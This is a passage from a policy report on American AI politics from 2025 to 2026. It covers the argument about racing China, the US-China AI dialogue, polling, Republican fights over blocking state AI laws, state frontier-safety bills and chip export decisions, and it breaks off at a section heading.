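China wants to lead in AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The paper also describes how fear of falling behind weakens the case for rules in Beijing, much as it does in the United States.

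Even so, Chinese developers work under stricter rules than American ones in some respects. Since August 2023, companies whose chatbots can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable when reviewers check a sample of 1,000. These rules are close to the prior approval that Altman called disastrous, and they did not stop Chinese companies from staying within months of the American frontier.

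Most of these tests concern politically forbidden content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt research and any model not offered to the Chinese public, so they restrict chatbot output much more than model development. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI, but following it is voluntary. American politicians can fairly say that China does not strictly regulate catastrophic risk, but they would be wrong to say that it does not regulate its AI developers.

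Some researchers go further and question whether China is racing to build superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his view, the real race towards AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. The evidence about China comes from what its officials say and do in public, so it could miss a secret programme. The paper also warns that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

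### Replies from both parties

One common reply is that an unsafe American system would be a loss whatever China did. Raja Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 House hearing that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until people knew it was safe. By September 2026 some Republicans were making similar arguments. Basu reported that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said a warning from Dario Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development". This reply is strongest when the risk is existential, since beating China to a system that nobody can control would be no victory. It is weaker when the risk is of ordinary accidents, because a country might reasonably accept some accidents to avoid military inferiority.

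Another reply is that security rules protect America's lead. A laboratory can spend billions of dollars on a model and lose much of its advantage if someone steals the files. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

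Republicans who dislike most AI rules can easily accept this point because it presents a requirement for American companies as a measure against China. But it justifies only some requirements, such as protecting a model's files from theft, which helps preserve the American lead. Testing whether a model might deceive its users has to be justified on other grounds.

The third common reply is that the two governments could agree to limits that bind both, so neither would fall behind by accepting them. This is the hardest reply to put into practice because each government would need a way to check that the other was complying. People who believe China will never restrain itself expect it to cheat, but those who think Beijing also fears losing control see room for a deal.

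Judging by their proposals, the camps dispute different premises of the race argument. Cruz and Mike Johnson largely accept it. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar's plan to require testing and reporting makes sense if those requirements don't slow anyone much. Cantwell also wants to beat China but disagrees with Cruz about how much harm rules would do. Josh Hawley, who wants both domestic rules and export controls, seems to think that keeping technology from China protects the lead better than deregulation does.

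Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar disagree most with this argument. Their proposed ban on superintelligence is designed to slow American developers, so they cannot reply that it would slow them only a little. They have to argue either that reaching superintelligence first is not worthwhile or that China would stop too. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about China's intentions would help them, but a secret Chinese programme would still be a serious problem for a ban that applied only in the United States.

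### The dialogue with Beijing

Trump has tested the premise about Chinese restraint more directly than most of his critics. The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024, under Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that session as one that prepared for later talks but produced no concrete cooperation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

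Official talks then stopped, and Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, while China wanted technical rather than political discussions. China's foreign ministry said more broadly that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

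The formal announcement came during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which agree that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for all artificial intelligence, not just systems that outperform people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Xi had agreed to the term. China's statement still called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

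Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration was planning to discuss these tests with China although no general federal law required American developers to run them.

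Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's remarks and a similar summary from Xinhua, which does not mention the military.

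The next day Trump said the countries could develop safeguards together, but he also repeated his slogan as "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, who thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems fair, since none of the measures either government described would limit how capable a model could become, and an incident channel works only if the side with the problem chooses to report it.

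Supporters of the talks in China also have modest expectations. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. One expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested joint exercises, a shared vocabulary for risks and exchanges on safety testing. She also worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Such cooperation could reduce that danger even if both countries kept competing.

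### Whether mentioning China changes people's minds

If the race argument persuades voters, people who hear about China should become less willing to support limits on AI. The closest experiment is an old one. In 2018 researchers surveyed 2,000 American adults, who all read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how they then assigned people at random to read one of three short news articles or none:

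- One article quoted a national security official and said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- One quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The article about staying ahead had little effect. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions. It reduced support for more American investment in military AI by 27%. Support for military investment and support for cooperation with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people did not generally see them as opposites.

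This is weak evidence about the present dispute. The researchers asked about military spending and cooperation, not whether the government should regulate AI companies. All respondents, including those who read no article, had already seen the words "arms race", which may have hidden some of the effect of mentioning China. The survey also came more than four years before most Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

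*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States*, an experimental study of foreign policy in general, found that messages about the threat from China increased support for assertive policies by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the message came from, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. If opinion on AI works the same way, talk of China could make voters in both parties more hawkish without bringing their views on regulation any closer.

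Surveys that present the trade-off directly suggest that the argument has some appeal, but that most respondents usually still favor regulation. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% of respondents found arguments against regulation convincing, yet majorities in both parties still supported all five domestic proposals. The 1,202 respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily, according to the questionnaire in Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the survey had no comparison group that answered without seeing the arguments.

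*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April 2026 poll that made voters choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Most chose stricter rules, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats. America's New Majority Project found more support for the race argument when it asked whether rapid AI development at home or the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was the greater danger to Americans. More people chose the Communist Party, but only a minority wanted rapid development.

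## 2025 to 2026: the attempts to block state AI laws and the Republican split

Congress had passed no general law regulating AI developers, so the rules that Cruz and Sacks objected to came mostly from the states. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That attempt and another later in the year failed, largely because other Republicans opposed them.

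### A ten-year ban and the broadband money

The R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer works, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Cruz raised the idea at his May 2025 hearing on the AI race, where Altman told him he found it hard to see how OpenAI would follow 50 separate rulebooks (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The House Energy and Commerce Committee then added to Trump's budget bill a ten-year ban on states "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Caldwell 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

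Supporters of the ban chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions that aren't mainly about the budget, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have broken it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains that Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state would have had to leave AI unregulated for ten years to get part of a new $500 million fund for AI and broadband.

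The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, but it gave opponents a new argument. The fund was part of a $42.5 billion programme that extends internet access, largely in rural areas. Cruz said only the new money was at stake, but Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* replied that states could lose their share of the whole programme. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the link to broadband "backfired", because groups could now warn rural states about their internet funding as well as their AI laws.

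Marsha Blackburn, who had been the ban's loudest Republican critic, negotiated a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent. But critics said even an exempt law would be vulnerable if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the wording to lead to a lot of litigation, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

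### How a close vote became 99–1

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so removing the moratorium required the votes of all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed it. With Blackburn on Cruz's side, the moratorium looked safe on the morning of Monday 30 June.

In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen describes the next 20 hours. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, persuaded Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to spend the day attacking the compromise on his programme *War Room*. Davis claimed that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn to offer his audience's support. That evening she withdrew from the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell in filing an amendment to delete the moratorium. Bannon took credit, but Blackburn's office disputed that he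 had persuaded her.

Nguyen counted the Senate as now split 50–50. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then backed the amendment, which gave it a majority. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels, so the amendment may have had a majority slightly earlier. The moratorium's supporters hoped that Trump would publicly endorse it during the night. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump issued no statement.

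After 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted against his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

The final count is therefore weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. While the outcome was still in doubt, only four or five Republicans had openly opposed the moratorium. Once it was certain to lose, the others had no reason to go on record for an unpopular provision, and 52 Republicans voted to remove it. Cruz and Cantwell both voted for removal and both still wanted a federal law, though very different ones. Cruz told reporters later that month that the idea of a moratorium would "absolutely" return, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it left time to write a national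 framework.

The vote shows that supporting the moratorium was politically risky. Republican leaders had a majority and the president's private approval, yet almost none of their members would defend it in public.

### What the Republican dissenters objected to

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote in a letter of 27 June that for Congress to take away the states' power without a public debate was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, which included Brian Kemp of Georgia and Spencer Cox of Utah. They supported the rest of Trump's bill and his goal of AI dominance. They also accepted that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China, but wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people in this fight".

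Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the ban. When she found out, she said Congress should be "reducing federal power and preserving state power", the Washington Examiner reported. She threatened to oppose the final version if it still contained the ban, which mattered because the House had passed the bill by a single vote.

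Other Republicans were mainly concerned about children. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, had just helped pass a law on AI and child protection. If Congress blocked the law, she would have had to wait until 2027 to respond, because the Texas legislature meets every two years. Blackburn pointed out that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on deepfakes of artists. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states", she said. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote to Congress in June 2025 that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

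Hawley worried most about jobs. He asked whether America would still have assistants, accountants, lawyers, factory workers and truck drivers, and said that if the enthusiasts were right, the change would match the Industrial Revolution. A company that promises to automate most office work can hardly call fears about office jobs baseless. In 2026 Hawley presented Republicans with a choice between being "the party of the donor class and the share price" and being the party of the worker and the family, according to Feedbagel's summary, *GOP faces internal divide over AI policy as Hawley leads populist revolt*.

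Bannon and Davis distrusted the people who run the companies. Davis said that "AI oligarchs" hated conservatives and wanted to steal copyrighted work, harm children for profit and silence their opponents. Bannon said he objected to "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", and named Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. He grouped Sacks with Amodei, whose company Sacks would accuse of fearmongering a few months later. When Blackburn left the compromise, she warned that technology companies could "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix (2025), *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She was defending state regulation with the same Republican complaint about censorship that Sacks used against safety rules.

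Some objections were religious, though religious conservatives did not all want the same thing. The National Association of Evangelicals opposed the moratorium, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In May, a group of ministers wrote to the White House asking for the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" and saying they did not want to slow it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said evangelicals had a deeper concern because they believe God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who appears on *War Room*, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors".

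Allen's objection resembles the secular fear of losing control of AI. A few politicians voiced that fear more directly. Greene said that nobody knew "what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years", and that even experts admitted this. After the vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". But she did not say how AI might escape control, and her first complaint was about states' rights.

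Most of these objections would stand even if catastrophic risk were negligible. The governors' letter cited laws on copyright, personal likeness, sexual images and disclosure, but none on frontier models. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have exempted several laws that Blackburn cared about while still letting Congress block state rules on weapons risks or loss of control. Some of the dissenters might have accepted it if its wording had been tighter.

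### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. It can adjust a chatbot's settings for one state, but it can't sensibly train a separate model for each. A rule on how companies build models can therefore affect the whole country even if only California adopts it. Schneier reports in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that Vance argued federal law should stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Schneier calls this a sign of creeping polarisation. Vance's wording was partisan, but the objection to one state setting rules for the whole country also appeals to federalists, since Texans cannot vote out the Californians who write them.

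The number of state proposals adds to the concern. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the association, gave an example of conflicting rules, saying that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. He warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too difficult, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

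Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Oracle, said that 50 sets of rules would also make it harder for companies that don't build AI to adopt it. His argument fits the view that a country gains from AI mainly by spreading it through the economy. Tillis drew a comparison with China, where "they're not doing this on a province level", and said that state rules were like putting water in America's petrol tank. Mike Johnson had called the moratorium vital to national security.

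Supporters also argued that Congress should act soon. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). People come to depend on each new law, and officials have the job of enforcing it.

The financial evidence for preemption is weak. The trade association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also rests on the association's own assumptions. Many of the state laws the association counted concern hiring, deepfakes or privacy, so its count is a poor measure of how many rules a frontier developer faces.

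The case for a national standard is strongest for catastrophic risk, since only a few companies build frontier models and a disaster would not stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle such risks. But the 2025 moratorium contained no federal standard to replace the state rules. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said it offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Congress had failed for years to pass a national privacy law, partly because members could not agree on preemption, so a five-year pause could easily have ended with no federal AI law.

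Two polls from December 2025 reflect this difference. Reyner (2025) reported that 53% of voters preferred one national standard and 33% preferred separate state standards. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* reported that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose efforts to stop states from regulating AI. Advocacy groups on opposite sides paid for the two surveys. Voters can consistently hold both views, wanting one good federal law but objecting to the removal of state laws before it exists.

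### The defence bill and Trump's December order

Cruz said in September 2025 that his idea was "not at all dead", and Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a House bill for a temporary moratorium. In November Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump backed the effort openly, but Sanders and Cox still opposed it, as did a third Republican governor, Ron DeSantis of Florida, according to Justin in *Republican governors criticize Trump push to ban state AI rules*.

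Democrats mostly opposed the plan, though their leaders were slower to say so. In a letter dated 26 November, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and her co-signers expressed "strong opposition". Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, avoided taking a position in early December, saying the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". The defence bill went ahead without the provision.

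On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. "We want to have one central source of approval", he told reporters. The order used several kinds of pressure:

- It told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that distorted AI's "truthful outputs" or burdened trade between states.
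- It made states with onerous laws ineligible for some broadband money, namely funds not needed for building networks.
- It asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to develop federal positions that might conflict with state rules.

The broadband penalty revived part of the Cruz plan, with officials instead of Congress deciding which states would lose money.

None of this cancelled a state law. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue, but he cannot override a valid state statute by order. A court would need to find that the state law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal law, and there was no general federal AI law. Alan Butler made this objection in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), four days after the signing. He runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for strong state rules,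 but supporters of preemption made much the same point. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a Republican and former Federal Trade Commission official, said the authority ultimately lies with Congress.

The administration carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's review and the work of both commissions had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems, were preempted where they conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

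Colorado had already replaced its law. After xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the original, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a new version on 14 May that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled by then. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If they did, the administration got a weaker state law without winning in court.

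### The framework of March 2026

The White House gave Congress a proposal on 20 March 2026. At four pages it was an outline for a bill, and it had no legal force. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and divided the subject between Washington and the states. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) described the main terms:

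| States would lose the power to | States would keep the power to |
|---|---|
| Regulate AI development | Enforce general laws on fraud, consumers and children |
| Penalise developers when someone else uses their product illegally | Decide where data centres go |
| Unduly burden the use of AI for things that are legal without it | Set rules for their own purchases of AI |

The items in the right-hand column addressed many of the complaints from 2025. The framework also covered electricity prices, censorship and creators' rights, and Chilson saw it as an attempt to "build a larger tent". The administration and House leaders hoped to attach preemption to bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

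Blackburn, who had her own AI bill, called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to an "important discussion". She did not endorse it, but her response was much friendlier than her response to the moratorium. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate New Jersey Democrat, said the framework lacked strong accountability for companies and would leave the industry as the "Wild West". The 2025 Republican dissenters, by contrast, had objected mainly to the moratorium's blocking of state laws.

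The concessions did less for state laws on catastrophic risk. A state could still prosecute a company for fraud, but a law requiring safety plans from frontier developers is a rule on AI development, which the framework would forbid. Republican states could lose laws too. Texas bans the development of AI that encourages suicide, self-harm or crime. A law professor quoted in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) said that a federal statute on these lines "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code".

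### Frontier-safety laws in the states

Democrats sponsored the best-known state laws on frontier models. In California, Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In New York, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Many Republican legislators voted for it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order. Democrats also hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in Illinois, where SB 315 addresses frontier developers.

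The clearest Republican comparison is Utah's HB 286, which Fiefia, a former Google salesperson, introduced in 2026. Like SB 53, it applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserved its heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Employees who reported problems could have sued if their employer retaliated. Fiefia also added a duty to publish a child-protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to access.

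| Measure | Sponsors | Legislature | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Wiener, Democrat | Passed, September 2025 | Newsom, Democrat, signed |
| New York RAISE Act | Bores and Gounardes, Democrats | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul, Democrat, signed |
| Utah HB 286 | Fiefia, Republican | Approved by a House committee, died in the Senate | Never reached him |

HB 286 passed its House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader in the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Many things affect a local primary, so his win does not prove that voters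 wanted the bill, but they plainly did not punish him for it.

Utah Republicans were willing to advance HB 286 until the White House intervened, although most voting Republicans in California's Assembly had opposed SB 1047. SB 1047 could have stopped some model releases, whereas HB 286 mostly required disclosure. One committee vote in Utah is limited evidence, but it suggests that some Republican legislators will accept rules on catastrophic risk if the rules are light enough and a Republican proposes them.

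Elsewhere, Republican states have more often dealt with particular harms. The Texas law, which passed with support from both parties, requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. In December 2025, Governor DeSantis of Florida proposed an "AI bill of rights" mainly about children, privacy and data centres. Both states went against the administration's preference for leaving AI to Washington, but neither measure was a counterpart to SB 53.

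### Whether a federal law would be a ceiling or a floor

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft framework that later became the FRONTIER Act. It would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years in return for federal duties on frontier developers, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This was a better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal duties. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI", joined 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states in warning that companies would use the freeze in court against other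 state laws.

The version introduced in July was narrower. It would protect state laws on children, general consumer law and rules for businesses that use AI. But it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of HB 286 and of most other frontier-safety proposals.

After Democrats won Congress in November, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. Suppose federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an accident and a state required a report within 72 hours, as New York does. A ceiling would replace the state's deadline with the federal one, while a floor would keep the state's stricter deadline and override only weaker state rules. A floor would be harder to apply if, for example, a state required faster reports but fewer audits, because somebody would have to decide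 whether its law was more protective overall.

A floor would keep the protections that state lawmakers value, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which is what they most want Congress to end. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democratic votes alone could pass such a bill in the House but not in the Senate. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Fiefia planned to bring his own bill back to the Utah legislature in 2027.

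## January 2025 to October 2026: whether to sell advanced chips to China

Republicans fought mostly among themselves over state AI laws, but members of both parties in Congress opposed the White House over chips because it was willing to sell China more than they wanted. The White House usually prevailed because the Commerce Department can change its licence policy without a vote. None of the main chip bills had become law by the end of October 2026.

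### Biden's country tiers

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Israel and Switzerland, could buy only about 50,000 top chips through 2027, though trusted companies could apply for more. The rule also required a licence to export the files of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

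The limits were meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. Nvidia campaigned against it, and seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, to withdraw it. They feared that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers.

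The Trump administration announced the withdrawal on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. That same week, Trump promoted large chip deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But his officials had just become stricter than Biden's about direct sales to China.

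### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In practice this was a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume sales of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold to China under licence.

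The revenue share raised a legal problem as well as a strategic one. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Six Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner of Virginia, asked Trump to abandon the arrangement. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, had already objected to the sales themselves. He told Lutnick that the H20 was better than anything Chinese manufacturers could produce in quantity.

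*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes the reversals as a departure from the long-standing position that national security controls are not negotiable. That is largely right, and it helps explain why Republicans who trusted Trump on most subjects wanted a law on chip exports, since a president who can trade one chip ban for magnets can also trade away the next.

### Permission to sell the H200

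On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The United States would take 25% this time, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X on the same terms. To avoid calling this an export tax, the government collected it as a tariff when the chips, mostly made in Taiwan, passed through the United States on their way to China. Khawam notes that critics doubt the tariff's legality too.

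A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 moved both chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers screened users to prevent military use of the chips. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed 50% of that chip's sales in the United States. Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms. But Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges", because a buyer could move the chips once they were inside China.

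Few chips went to China at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the department had been licensing more Chinese buyers. A lack of American permission was therefore no longer the main obstacle.

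Nvidia's revenue from H200s in China then grew to $2.4 billion in the three months to the end of October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved by May.

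### What the chips can do

The processing score in the export rules is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training models. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, matters more for running them. A chatbot must read much of the model from memory again to produce each new word, so a chip that calculates quickly but has slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

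| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Banned April 2025, permitted again from July |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Not permitted |

A buyer would need about 15 H20s, or slightly more than two H200s, to match the processing power of one B200. The H20 is much less limited when running a finished model, which depends more on bandwidth, because it has half the B200's bandwidth. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and Moolenaar called it a real help to Chinese developers, but they were mostly thinking of different uses.

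The H200's score is almost seven times the H20's. The January rule admitted chips with a score below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which let in the H200 and the MI325X but kept out Blackwell. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, Vera Rubin, as Business Today noted. A buyer can make up for some of the gap by linking more chips, but this requires more electricity and networking.

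### The case for keeping China dependent

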